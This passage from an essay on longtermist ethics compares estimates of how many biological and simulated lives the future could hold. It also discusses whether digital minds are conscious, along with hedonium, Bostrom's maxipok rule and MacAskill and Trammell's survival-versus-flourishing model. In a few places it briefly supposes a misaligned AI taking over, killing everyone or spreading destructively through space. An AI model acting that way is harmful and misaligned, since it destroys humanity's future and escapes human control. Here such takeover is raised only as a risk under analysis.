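The best-known figures come from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that LessWrong reposted as *How big is the cosmic endowment*. Probes travelling at half the speed of light could reach about 6 × 10¹⁸ stars before the expansion of the universe puts the rest out of range, and probes travelling at 99% of the speed of light could reach about 2 × 10²⁰. Bostrom assumes that one star in ten has a habitable planet, with a billion people on it for a billion years. That averages 10¹⁵ lives per star, or about 10³⁵ in total. If people live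 in large rotating space stations instead of on planets, the total rises to perhaps 10⁴³.

His figure for simulated minds starts from a *Dyson sphere*, a shell of solar collectors that captures most of a star's light, or about 10²⁶ watts. Physics sets a minimum energy cost for erasing one bit of information, called the *Landauer limit*. Computers close to that limit could perform about 10⁴⁷ operations per second on a star's output. A star shines for about 10¹⁸ seconds, and simulating a brain for a hundred years takes about 10²⁷ operations, so the total is

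10²⁰ stars × 10⁴⁷ operations per second × 10¹⁸ seconds ÷ 10²⁷ operations per life = 10⁵⁸ lives

Bostrom regards this estimate as conservative. A civilization could wait for the universe to cool, because computation takes less energy at lower temperatures, or use reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits. But he also assumes no alien civilizations are in the way. One commenter on the repost thought competition with aliens might cut humanity's share by a factor of a thousand, which would still leave 10⁵⁵ lives.

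### Why the estimates differ so much

These figures describe how many people *could* live, while Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, estimates how many to expect. For a humanity that stays on Earth, he assumes 11 billion lives per century for a million years, or about 10¹⁴ lives. The million years is a cautious figure based on natural extinction risks and how long mammal species typically last. Newberry accepts that people might destroy themselves much sooner. That would remove at most a million years from the estimate, whereas a civilization that learned to protect itself could last hundreds of millions of years longer.

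He notes that the Sun emits about two billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. At the same energy per person, the Solar System could support 2 × 10¹⁹ people, or about 10²⁷ lives over 2.5 billion years. For simulated minds, he assumes only 1% of the Sun's output and 20 watts per mind, about what a human brain uses. The Sun could then run about 10²³ of them, or 5,000 for each biological human it could support.

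Newberry makes an arithmetic error when he extends his estimate to the Milky Way. With 10¹¹ stars, the galaxy should support about 2 × 10³⁰ biological humans, but he gives 10²⁵ and carries the error into his figure for the reachable universe. He gets 10⁴⁵ biological lives and 10⁵⁴ simulated ones, or a billion simulated lives for each biological one. Correcting the error raises the biological total to about 2 × 10⁵⁰, and the ratio is again about 5,000 to one.

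Newberry's overall expectation of about 10³⁰ lives is also hard to reconcile with his scenarios, since a one-in-a-million chance of 10⁴⁵ lives alone contributes 10³⁹. In another example, a sceptical reader puts the chance of settling the Solar System at one in ten thousand and rules out anything larger. Newberry reports that this reader should expect 10²⁸ lives, but the inputs he lists give about 10²³. Both numbers are far larger than the 100 billion people who have lived so far.

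| Estimate | What it covers | Biological lives | Simulated lives | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom 2003 | Virgo Supercluster, one century | 10²³ | 10³⁸ | 10¹⁵ |
| Bostrom 2013 | Accessible universe, all time | 10³² | 10⁵² | 10²⁰ |
| Bostrom 2014 | Reachable universe, all time | 10³⁵ | 10⁵⁸ | 10²³ |
| Newberry, as published | Reachable universe, all time | 10⁴⁵ | 10⁵⁴ | 10⁹ |
| Newberry, corrected | Reachable universe, all time | 2 × 10⁵⁰ | 10⁵⁴ | 5,000 |

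In Newberry's estimates, space settlement increases the total number of lives the most. Expanding from Earth to the reachable universe multiplies the number of biological lives by 10³¹ even before the correction, while simulation multiplies the total by at most a billion. In Bostrom's 2013 figures, simulation has the larger effect, multiplying the number of lives by 10²⁰ after settlement has multiplied it by 10¹⁶.

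Much of this disagreement is about how biological humans would live. Bostrom assumes they live on planets, which catch only a tiny fraction of their stars' light, so almost any use of the rest looks like a huge improvement. If they lived on space stations instead, his 2014 ratio would fall from 10²³ to 10¹⁵. Newberry assumes humans use all the light, at about 16 megawatts each. The two also disagree about computers, because Bostrom's 2014 estimate assumes a simulated mind runs on roughly a thousandth of a watt.

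Whether distant galaxies can be settled may also depend on whether minds can be simulated. *Digital People FAQ*, by the writer Holden Karnofsky, points out that simulated people could live comfortably anywhere that computers can run. If such minds are impossible, distant galaxies may be much harder to settle, so multiplying the two probabilities as if they were independent is too simple.

The Doomsday Argument is a reason to doubt all the large totals. If 10³⁰ people will ever live, anyone alive today is among the very first, which looks like an extraordinary coincidence. A smaller total would make this less surprising. Newberry replies that, on a principle called the self-indication assumption, people should reason as if they were a random draw from all *possible* observers. A larger future contains more observers, so one's own existence is evidence for it, and this exactly cancels the Doomsday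 Argument. The principle is controversial too, since it favours universes with more observers before considering any astronomical evidence. Newberry adds that the Doomsday Argument provides at most a starting estimate, which people should revise using evidence about technology and natural risks.

### More welfare from the same resources

All these totals count lives of roughly human length and quality. Pablo (2022) says in an Effective Altruism Forum entry that "humans" is only a convenient unit. A commenter on the LessWrong repost wondered whether that unit would suit a society of swarms, in which no individual is the main bearer of value.

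Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that simulated minds could get much more wellbeing than humans from the same resources. They call a being that is superhumanly good at this a *super-beneficiary*. The idea resembles Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarianism seems to require them.

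The simplest advantage of digital minds is that a computer can copy an adult mind as soon as hardware is available, so their population could grow in a fraction of a human lifetime by an amount that would take humans centuries. But easy copying might also lead owners to delete minds whenever a more productive version appeared, which would produce huge numbers of short lives. If death is bad in itself, and not only because it ends a good life, this turnover would reduce the value of the future.

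Simulated minds would also need fewer resources than humans. They could enjoy virtual houses and travel, and they would not suffer from disease or ageing. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy for one month of human life could sustain ten simulated minds for a year, which is 120 months of life in total.

Simulated minds could fit more life into each year by running faster. Computer circuits switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, and Shulman and Bostrom think simulated minds could run at least thousands of times faster than human ones. A mind running at a thousand times human speed would experience a thousand years in one calendar year. But doubling the speed takes roughly twice the hardware, so a given amount of hardware supports about the same total experience at any speed. Bostrom's total of 10⁵⁸ lives already counts experienced time, so multiplying it by a further factor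 for speed would count the same gain twice.

An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, argues that Shulman and Bostrom blur the difference between one being with enormous welfare (a "super-beneficiary") and an enormous number of beings. Copying adds beings without making any of them a super-beneficiary. The total view treats the two cases alike, but someone who thinks that many small benefits can't outweigh one large loss may treat them very differently.

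Extending the range of pleasure would raise the welfare of each mind. Shulman and Bostrom suggest an evolutionary reason why the worst human pains seem stronger than the best pleasures. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal or mating affects those chances as much per second. Natural selection therefore favored extreme pain more than extreme pleasure. A designer would not face this constraint, and could perhaps make minds whose pleasures were at least as intense as the worst torments.

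The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* questions whether such pleasures are possible. If people act mainly to relieve unmet needs, there may be nothing better than complete contentment. In an Epicurean tradition, the absence of pain is likewise the greatest possible pleasure. On these views, a designer could eliminate suffering but couldn't create a pleasure as good as the worst agony is bad.

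Other accounts of wellbeing suggest other designs. If wellbeing is getting what one wants, a programmer could create a mind whose only desire, that the universe contain at least fourteen stars, is already satisfied. Most people would find this a poor way to improve the future, and some philosophers hold that such unreasonable preferences don't count toward wellbeing. On an objective-list view, simulated minds might do better through deeper friendships and more ambitious projects.

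The best size for a mind is also unlikely to be the human size. Suppose a civilization divides resources M among minds of size s, and the welfare of each mind is proportional to sᵏ. There are M/s minds, so

total welfare = (M / s) × sᵏ = M × sᵏ⁻¹

If a mind's welfare grows as the cube of its size, as in Yudkowsky's calculation about growing minds, doubling the size of every mind halves their number and quadruples total welfare. If welfare grows as the square root of size, smaller minds are better, and cutting each mind to a quarter of its size doubles the total. Human-sized minds are best only if something special happens near that size, such as a threshold for consciousness.

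Taken to its limit, the search for efficiency leads to *hedonium*, matter arranged to produce the most happiness per unit of energy. Carl Shulman introduced the term in a 2012 essay, *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, and the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Hedonium* applies the idea to the resources of the whole universe. Hedonium might have no memories, friends or plans, because these use energy that could produce more pleasure. A hedonist who accepts the total view should regard a universe full of hedonium as the best feasible future, but on many objective-list views it would be nearly worthless.

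The vast capacity that makes the best futures so good could also produce terrible suffering. Shulman called matter arranged to produce the most pain *dolorium*, the opposite of hedonium, and suggested that the two might be equally energy-efficient. If so, a hedonist who gives a universe of hedonium the value 1 should give an equally large universe of dolorium the value −1, and should consider a coin toss between them exactly as good as extinction. Simon Knutsson objects that Shulman's comparison leaves out the work of designing and building the hardware, and that pain might be easier to produce.

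### Could a simulated mind have a welfare?

Shulman and Bostrom assume that a suitably designed AI could be conscious. The assumption fits *functionalism*, the view that a state is a pain or a thought because of the role it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. If functionalism is true, a computer with the right organization would feel what a brain feels.

*Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (1995), defends a version of this view with a thought experiment. Surgeons replace one of a woman's neurons with a chip that responds to every signal exactly as the neuron did, so the rest of her brain and her behaviour carry on as before. They replace the other neurons one by one until her whole brain consists of chips, and she still says that she sees a bright red apple.

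If the final brain has no experiences, they must have either vanished suddenly or faded along the way. If they vanished suddenly, a single neuron out of billions made the difference between a full inner life and none, which would be strange. If they faded, at some stage the woman would be seeing a faint pink while sincerely reporting a bright red, and would be wrong about her own experience even though she was reasoning normally. Chalmers finds both possibilities implausible and concludes that her experience stays the same throughout.

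A critic can deny that the chips are possible. Besides exchanging electrical signals, neurons respond to hormones, use up nutrients and repair themselves, and a replacement that did all of this might have to be another living cell. The thought experiment also ends with a brain-shaped network of chips, so extending its conclusion to software on an ordinary computer requires further argument. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on the physical pattern of cause and effect inside a system, so a conventional computer could simulate a whole brain without feeling anything.

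The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, doubts that computation is enough for consciousness. A brain has no clean division like the one between software and the machine that runs it, because what a neuron does depends on what it is made of and how it stays alive. Seth thinks experience may be rooted in the way living bodies regulate and maintain themselves. On this kind of account, a simulated brain may not be conscious.

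Seth thinks AI is unlikely to become conscious on its current path of development, but he finds consciousness more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things. Even if he is right, a future civilization might build artificial minds from suitable living material. It could still improve their welfare, but each mind would need much more resources than the simulated minds behind Bostrom's largest numbers.

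Surveys suggest that many experts expect conscious machines, though opinion is far from settled. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts in fields including AI, philosophy and digital minds research. The median respondent gave a 90% chance that computers could in principle have subjective experience, and a 65% chance that someone will have created such a system by 2100. People who study digital minds probably take them more seriously than most, so the sample may lean towards high answers.

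A larger survey, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola, Chalmers and colleagues, 2025), covered 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public. The median researcher gave a 70% chance that AI with subjective experience will exist by 2100 and a 10% chance that it never will. The median member of the public gave 60% and 25%. AI researchers are not specialists in consciousness, so their answers are weak evidence about whether Seth is right, but they do show that a credence close to zero would be unusual.

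The surveys also don't settle how much simulated lives would be worth. A machine might have experiences without enjoying or disliking anything, and some theories of wellbeing don't require experience at all. Shulman and Bostrom note that a system can have preferences in the sense of pursuing goals intelligently, and that on some theories satisfying those preferences is enough for wellbeing.

### What a small credence does to the total

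Suppose a civilization could fill the reachable universe with biological humans, and call the value of that future one unit. With the same resources, it could run K times as many simulated minds with equally good lives. Let q be the probability that simulated minds count as much as humans. If the civilization learns the answer before it chooses, the expected value is

q × K + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 + q(K − 1)

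The estimates above put K anywhere from 5,000 to 10²³. The table shows how many times simulation multiplies the expected value of the future.

| | K = 5,000 | K = 10¹⁵ | K = 10²³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.01% | 1.5 | 10¹¹ | 10¹⁹ |
| q = 1% | 51 | 10¹³ | 10²¹ |
| q = 50% | 2,500 | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 5 × 10²² |

On Bostrom's figures, someone who is 99% sure that simulated minds don't count should still expect nearly all the value to come from them, unless it is a mistake to let small probabilities of vast value decide the matter. But on the corrected version of Newberry's figures, a sceptic who gives simulated minds a 0.01% chance of counting should raise their estimate of the future's expected value by only half. The usual claim that any small credence is enough for simulated minds to dominate therefore depends on the larger estimates of K.

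If we are unsure whether simulated minds count, averaging the percentage of possible value that a future achieves gives a misleading answer. Suppose there is a 1% chance that they count, and that if they do, the best future is worth K = 5,000 times as much as a future of biological humans. If they don't, the biological future is the best one possible. A human life is worth the same in both cases, so the biological future is worth one unit either way, while the best future has an expected value of about 51 units (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 5,000). The biological future is therefore worth about 2% of the best one. Averaging the percentages it achieves in the two cases, 100% and 0.02%, would instead give 99%.

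The formula also assumes that the civilization discovers whether simulated minds count. If it has to choose without knowing, running only simulated minds has an expected value of qK. This beats the biological future if q is greater than 1/K, but it leaves a probability of 1 − q that the universe contains nobody who matters. Dividing the resources equally would be much safer, because the civilization would achieve at least half of the available value whichever answer is correct.

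### When the number of minds cancels out

The factor K separates the best future from an acceptable one only if the acceptable future leaves the capacity unused. Assume that simulated minds do count, that the best future uses all its resources to run them, and that an acceptable future uses a share s for the same purpose and the rest for biological humans. If all the lives are equally good, the value of the acceptable future is

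((1 − s) + s × K) / K = s + (1 − s) / K

When s is zero, the acceptable future is worth 1/K as much as the best one, which could be one part in 10²³. When s is 10%, it is worth about 0.1 as much, whether K is a million or 10²³, because K multiplies the value of both futures and so cancels. If the simulated minds in the acceptable future also have lives only a fifth as good as those in the best one, the ratio falls to about 0.02. That gap comes from how people use the capacity and how good they make the lives.

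The examples of acceptable futures therefore fare very differently. The ten-billion-per-star future has a biological population and loses all the value that its unused starlight could have provided. The Pretty Good future wastes no resources, and its fairly happy lives can be simulated. K then cancels, and this future falls short only because better or more efficient minds are possible.

On a person-affecting view, billions of new simulated people may add nothing to the value of a future. Computing power could still matter a great deal to people alive now, because if they could move their minds onto computers, some could gain thousands of years of experience every calendar year. A few existing people might then use capacity that a total utilitarian would give to new people.

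Creating many new minds need not leave biological humans poor. Shulman and Bostrom consider giving 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. A total utilitarian would find this almost as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. With 10²⁰ reachable stars, humans would still have 10¹⁶, and Shulman and Bostrom think that from an ordinary human point of view this could be more than 90% as good as having everything.

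Making such an arrangement last is harder. If simulated minds could vote, they would soon outnumber human voters and could rewrite the rules on property. If they had an equal claim to a basic income, rapid copying could push each payment below what a human needs to survive. People who foresee this might refuse to create simulated minds at all, and could still build a future that most people today would welcome. Shulman and Bostrom suggest limiting copying and making each mind share its vote with its copies. They also suggest designing most simulated minds to support the arrangement, though they question whether designing a mind to consent is acceptable.

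## If catastrophe is avoided, is most of the value already secured?

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Nick Bostrom advises anyone trying to do good impartially to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", which is any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He calls this rule *maxipok*. Under it, a civilization with ten billion people around every star counts as a success, and so does one that fills the universe with happy simulated minds. People who follow the rule don't need to know how much better one OK outcome is than another.

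An *existential catastrophe* is the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. The second part of this definition covers disasters that humans survive, such as a global dictatorship that never ends, or a takeover by an AI that produces nothing of value but keeps some humans alive, much as people conserve giant pandas.

The case for the rule rests on the size of the future. Take Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives for a humanity that stays on Earth. Cutting the risk of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point then saves an expected

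10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

Hardly any other project could save a hundred million people. Bostrom had already compared survival with the rapid settlement of space in *Astronomical Waste*, where he told utilitarians to make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". He offered maxipok as a rule of thumb, so a few exceptions would not refute it.

This reasoning puts survival ahead of faster growth and most ways of helping people alive today, but not ahead of improving the lives of everyone who comes later. On the total view, making all 10¹⁶ lives 1% better would be as valuable as saving 10¹⁴ lives, a million times the gain just calculated.

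### Two clusters of futures

A paper from the research group that published *Better Futures*, Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), splits the effect of any action in two. Let P be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. An action that moves these from P₀ and K₀ to P₁ and K₁ changes expected value by

(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

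The first term is the action's *existential impact* and the second is its *trajectory impact*. Maxipok works well if nearly all the value of the best available actions comes from their existential impact.

An action's existential impact and trajectory impact can have opposite signs. Suppose terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove the danger, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural diversity, making civilization 5% less valuable at all later times. If K₀ is 1, the existential impact is +0.01 and the trajectory impact is −0.05. Following maxipok would mean choosing the world government, even though it reduces expected value by 0.04.

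One can rule out such cases by assuming that futures fall into two tight clusters, one near zero and the other at a very high value, and that nobody can move a future outside both clusters. Forethought calls this assumption *Dichotomy*. Bostrom acknowledged that existential risk is a less useful concept if plausible futures are spread continuously between very bad and very good.

He also suggested why they might not be. Many civilizations that start out good enough might gradually approach the best possible course, so that a society on track for 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve 90%. Forethought replies with the case of an immortal dictator who controls the whole world. The society's value would depend on the wishes of the dictator, who might never discover what is good, or might discover it and not care.

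A ceiling on value could also produce two clusters, if it were low enough for most surviving civilizations to come near it. But if it were so low that the present world is already close to it, a long future would have little to add, so the ceiling would have to fall within a fairly narrow range.

The best uses of resources might be so much better than the rest that every other use is worth almost nothing by comparison. Forethought sets the threshold for this claim at roughly a thousand to one. Almost all possible arrangements of matter are worthless, but that is a poor reason to believe the claim, because future people won't choose among them at random, just as General Motors doesn't assemble car parts at random.

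A choice between two ten-year periods tests the same claim against ordinary preferences. In the first, every moment is as good as the best experiences of your life. The second has three days of the best experience any being could have, followed by neutral existence for the rest. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days, so if only the total value matters, anyone who thinks the best possible experience is more than about 1,200 times as good as the best human one should choose the second. Forethought expects most people to prefer the first or to be unsure, but treats this as modest evidence because people may be unable to imagine what the three days would be like.

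Even a thousandfold difference would not guarantee two clusters. If several groups divide the galaxies and one group puts its 30% of the resources to the best use, the future is worth about 0.3. A slightly larger or smaller share gives a slightly different value, and people alive now might influence the shares. The same objection applies if only some groups approach the best course.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Against Maxipok* argued that maxipok may be valuable as a rule of thumb even if a strong form of it is false. Bostrom also presented it as a rule of thumb. Such a rule can be worth following when exceptions are rare or hard to recognize. Whether exceptions to maxipok are rare depends on how much surviving futures vary in value and whether anyone can change that value.

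### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, reduce the comparison to a product of two numbers:

expected value of the future ≈ S × F

*Surviving*, or S, is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. *Flourishing*, or F, is the expected value of the future if that loss doesn't happen, as a fraction of the value of the best feasible future.

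MacAskill illustrates the model with S = 0.8 and F = 0.1, which are close to his own estimates. He thinks F is low mainly because great futures are a narrow target that later generations may not aim at. With these values, the expected value is 0.08. Perfect survival would raise it to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Perfect flourishing would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, or 36 times as much. Increasing F from 0.1 to 0.125 would do as much good as removing every risk to survival.

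In general, perfect survival adds (1 − S) × F and perfect flourishing adds S × (1 − F), so

ratio = [S / (1 − S)] ÷ [F / (1 − F)]

The first bracket is the odds of surviving, and the second is calculated as if F were a probability too. The ratio grows quickly when S is close to 1 and F is close to 0.

| S | F | Gain from perfect survival | Gain from perfect flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
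| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |

If S stays at 0.8, the ratio falls to 12 when F is 0.25 and to 4 when F is 0.5. The two gains are equal when F is 0.8, and survival offers the larger gain when F is higher. Someone who expects nearly all surviving civilizations to do very well should therefore agree with Bostrom.

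A high risk of catastrophe also weakens the argument. In the discussion *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, MacAskill points out that if F is 10% or less, flourishing has more room for improvement than survival as long as the risk is below 90%. But at a risk of 80% and an F of 10%, it has only 2.25 times as much room.

The figure of 36 also assumes that each problem is solved while the other remains. If people had already achieved perfect flourishing, perfect survival would add 0.2 instead of 0.02, because every world it saved would be a great one. If they had already achieved perfect survival, perfect flourishing would add 0.9. The gain from flourishing is still 4.5 times as large, but success at either task makes the other more valuable.

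A larger difficulty is where to draw the line between surviving and not surviving. MacAskill and Trammell count a future as near zero if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero, or 0.001 on the usual scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustrative value for common-sense utopia, on a theory with no ceiling, is 0.0001. On that theory, a civilization that settles permanently into common-sense utopia does not count as surviving in this technical sense.

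The ratio depends heavily on which meaning S has. Suppose extinction has a 20% chance, permanent common-sense utopia a 72% chance and the best feasible future an 8% chance. If S has its everyday meaning, it is 0.8, F is about 0.1 and the ratio is 36. If S has its technical meaning, only the best future counts as survival, so S is 0.08 and F is 1. Perfect flourishing then adds nothing and perfect survival adds 0.92, so the ratio is 0, even though the probability and value of each future are unchanged.

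A defender of maxipok could use this to argue that common-sense utopia, if permanent, is an existential catastrophe, since it drastically reduces what humanity could have achieved. Maxipok would then still hold, but an "OK outcome" would have to be far better than a future most people would call paradise, and people who followed the rule could no longer concentrate on preventing extinction and AI takeover. Both the figure of 36 and the usual advice to put survival first depend on using "survival" in its everyday sense.

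### Which worlds get saved?

Multiplying S by F can also mislead if the two are connected. Trammell, an economist, argues that a world that survives only because of an effort to prevent catastrophe was probably dangerous to begin with, and so is likely to be badly run in other ways.

The supplement to MacAskill's series works through an example. The world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and an F of 19%. A badly run one has a 38% risk and an F of 1%. On average, the risk is 20% and F is 10%. Now suppose that somebody prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. The probability that the world is badly run rises to

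(0.5 × 0.38) ÷ (0.5 × 0.38 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.95

The expected value of the saved world is therefore 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%, about a fifth of the original 10%. The example slightly understates the drop because F should be averaged over only the worlds that survive. Well-run worlds survive more often, so F is about 12% before the intervention rather than 10%.

The connection makes flourishing look better still. In this example, removing all the risk in both kinds of world raises expected value from 0.0962 to 0.1, a gain of 0.0038. Achieving perfect flourishing while leaving the risk unchanged adds 0.7038, about 185 times as much.

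The connection could also be reversed, with the worlds most in need of saving among the most valuable. Nobody knows how much capability the best possible algorithms could get from a given amount of computing power. If they could get a great deal, AI may become dangerous quickly, which makes takeover more likely, but a civilization that survives could also create more value with the same computers. MacAskill and Trammell think the first effect is stronger but call the matter debatable.

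They also think that if only *Homo sapiens* died out, another species on Earth would more likely than not develop a civilization in the hundreds of millions of years that remain. Aliens might also settle the galaxies that humans would have used. Either possibility reduces the loss from human extinction. But a commenter on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival* noted that a misaligned AI spreading at nearly the speed of light could destroy other civilizations too. Preventing that could be worth more than humanity's own future.

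### The chance of utopia and the chance of doom

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, written for people who accept total utilitarianism, reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler argument. It compares three outcomes of building superintelligent AI. In the first, the AI is misaligned and the future is worth nothing. In the second, the AI serves ordinary human values and creates the ten-billion-per-star future. In the third, the AI uses all available energy to create good experiences, which the author estimates is at least 10¹⁵ times better than the second. The author concludes that the chance of this utopia matters more than the chance of doom.

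Suppose the ten-billion-per-star future is worth 1 and the utopia is worth 10¹⁵. If the chance of misalignment is 20%, the chance of utopia is one in a million, and the ten-billion-per-star future has the remaining probability, then the ten-billion-per-star future contributes about 0.8 to expected value and the utopia contributes 10⁹. The utopia stops dominating only when its chance falls to around 10⁻¹⁵. One commenter asked what would follow if the chance were below 10⁻²⁵. The utopia would then contribute almost nothing to expected value, but such confidence is hard to justify when some people already hold utilitarian values and might try to build an AI that shares them.

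That the utopia supplies nearly all the expected value does not show that raising its chance is more important than reducing the chance of doom. A world has to avoid doom before it can become a utopia. If S is the chance of avoiding misalignment and h is the chance of utopia once misalignment is avoided, expected value is approximately

S × h × 10¹⁵

With S at 0.8, removing all risk of doom multiplies this by 1.25, while raising h from 1% to 2% multiplies it by 2. If h were already 90%, removing the risk of doom would do more than raising h to 100%. The factor of 10¹⁵ cancels because it is the same in every case. As in MacAskill's model, the comparison depends on how far S and h are from 1.

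The estimate is easy to reproduce. With Bostrom's 10²⁶ watts per star and Newberry's 20 watts per mind, one star can power 5 × 10²⁴ minds, which is 5 × 10¹⁴ times ten billion. More efficient computers would increase the figure, so "at least 10¹⁵" is a reasonable ratio between those two populations.

The smaller population is the doubtful part of the estimate. Another commenter objected that forecasters expect Earth alone to support more than ten billion people, even without advanced AI, simulated minds or any redesign of the planet. People with a superintelligent AI could transform planets and build space habitats, even if they never tried to maximize happiness. The table shows how the estimate changes if they use more of each star's energy, and if all lives are equally good.

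| How the civilization with ordinary values uses a star | People per star | Advantage of the utopia |
|---|---|---|
| Ten billion biological humans | 10¹⁰ | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| All the light for biological humans, at 16 megawatts each | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 800,000 |
| 1% of the light for simulated people | 5 × 10²² | 100 |
| 10% of the light for simulated people | 5 × 10²³ | 10 |

Almost all of the factor of 10¹⁵ therefore comes from assuming that the second civilization leaves nearly all its energy unused. There is some reason to assume this, since many people want a good life for themselves and their families and don't want to fill the galaxy with strangers. But some people do want very large populations, and if they controlled even 1% of the resources and used them for simulated people, the factor would shrink to 100.

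This correction matters only if the utopia is very unlikely. If h is 10%, cutting the advantage from 10¹⁵ to 100 raises F only from 0.1 to 0.109. If h is one in a million, the same change raises F from 0.000001 to about 0.01, and the civilization with ordinary values would then supply 99.99% of the expected value.

The utopia also faces the same objection as hedonium, and several commenters complained that it lacked love, friendship or meaningful challenges. One suggested that small concessions, such as letting the minds switch themselves off, could make it much more acceptable by ordinary standards. This option would lose little value because few happy minds would use it. The post's author later accepted a different correction, that an AI with partly utilitarian values could also achieve a large share of the value.

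Other readers pointed out that the three results leave out futures full of suffering. If a future could be as bad as the utopia is good, a one-in-a-million chance of it would cancel out an equal chance of utopia. In MacAskill's model, such futures lower F, so preventing them counts as work on flourishing. He estimates that, after allowing for moral uncertainty, suffering deserves perhaps 4 to 10 times as much weight as happiness. Though far from certain, he still suspects that pursuing the best futures matters more than preventing the worst ones, because he expects missed opportunities to be more common than deliberate harm and thinks the harm is hard to prevent.

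### Can anyone make surviving futures better?

A problem can be enormous even if no one has a useful way to work on it. MacAskill calls this question of *tractability* the strongest argument against his position, and it is why he claims only that flourishing and survival are of comparable priority.

MacAskill and Trammell judge the problem of flourishing to be around 100 times larger than the problem of survival, and 10 to 100 times more neglected. Before accounting for tractability, these estimates together favor work on flourishing by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. The two priorities would be about equal only if work on flourishing were thousands of times less tractable, or if the estimates of scale and neglectedness were too high.

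There are reasons to expect much more effort to go into preventing extinction than into improving the future beyond survival. Most people don't want to die, and they may pay to avoid extinction once they understand the danger. The US government values a reduction in the risk of death at about $10 million per life saved. At that rate, Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills them all by a tenth of a percentage point. Very few people care as much about how a civilization uses distant galaxies. The subject is therefore neglected, but its advocates also have to change what people care about, while advocates of survival only need to inform people of the danger. People who would lose power or wealth in a better future may also resist it.

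Improvements might not last, either. Extinction is permanent, but laws and values change, so the effects of today's politics could disappear over millions of years. Forethought answers that this century may bring *lock-in*, a state that civilization is extremely unlikely ever to leave. An AGI told to enforce a constitution could copy itself exactly, store backups in many places and check later versions against the original. Star systems might also be so easy to defend that whoever settles them first keeps them indefinitely. Forethought thinks lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction.

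If Forethought is wrong and the effects of everything except extinction fade, that would still only support a narrower rule than maxipok, namely to keep some civilization descended from humanity in existence. An AI that killed everyone and built its own civilization would satisfy this rule, so preventing AI takeover would no longer be a priority.

Some readers of the Forum post gave a different reason for putting survival first. People today know very little about what the best futures would be like, and a civilization that survives could use safe AI to study moral philosophy and design better institutions before making permanent choices. This is a good plan if the choices stay open, but an early lock-in would remove them. MacAskill shares much of this caution. He thinks committing to any particular vision now would be a great mistake, and hopes instead for what he calls *viatopia*, a state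 in which society is safe, keeps its options open and can guide itself towards near-best outcomes.

Many of Forethought's proposals are meant to keep those choices open. Governments could require major treaties on digital minds to be renewed at intervals, or agree to a temporary ban on claiming resources in space. They could prevent any one country or company from controlling AGI. Some of these measures would also reduce existential risk, since a permanent dictatorship can count as a catastrophe.

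Their effect on F doesn't need to be large to matter. With S at 0.8 and F at 0.1, raising F from 0.1 to 0.101 is worth as much as cutting the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 19.2%. But nobody can reliably measure how much a treaty clause or a delay in settling space would change F, and a policy that locks in the wrong institutions could lower it.

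## Why might a future that looks wonderful be worth only a fraction of the best one?

If great futures are a narrow target, as MacAskill believes, scale is only one reason. Others would apply even to a huge and contented civilization, and they originate in Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile.

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the minds that shape it inherit human values in detail. Each of his examples leaves out just one of those values. A mind without boredom might replay a single excellent experience forever. A mind that valued feelings, but not what the feelings were about, might feel as if it were making a discovery or helping a friend without ever doing either. A mind that placed no value on conscious experience might make real discoveries that nobody enjoys, though Yudkowsky admits he doesn't know whether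 such a mind is possible.

He thinks several omissions would be fatal, though not all. He would welcome a galaxy of strange beings whose goods he couldn't imagine and whose lives he could never understand. But he thinks such a galaxy will come about only if something with the power to create it also wants it.

The post mostly states this conclusion and leaves the defence to his earlier writing. It is also about minds that lack human values, whereas people in common-sense utopia still get bored, love their friends and have experiences. If common-sense utopia falls far short of the best future, the cause must be mistakes that happy people with ordinary values could make.

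### Mistakes in a world where people get what they want

Moorhouse and MacAskill address a position they call "easygoing liberalism". On this view, what matters is that people can live as they wish, so wealth and freedom are enough for a mostly-great future.

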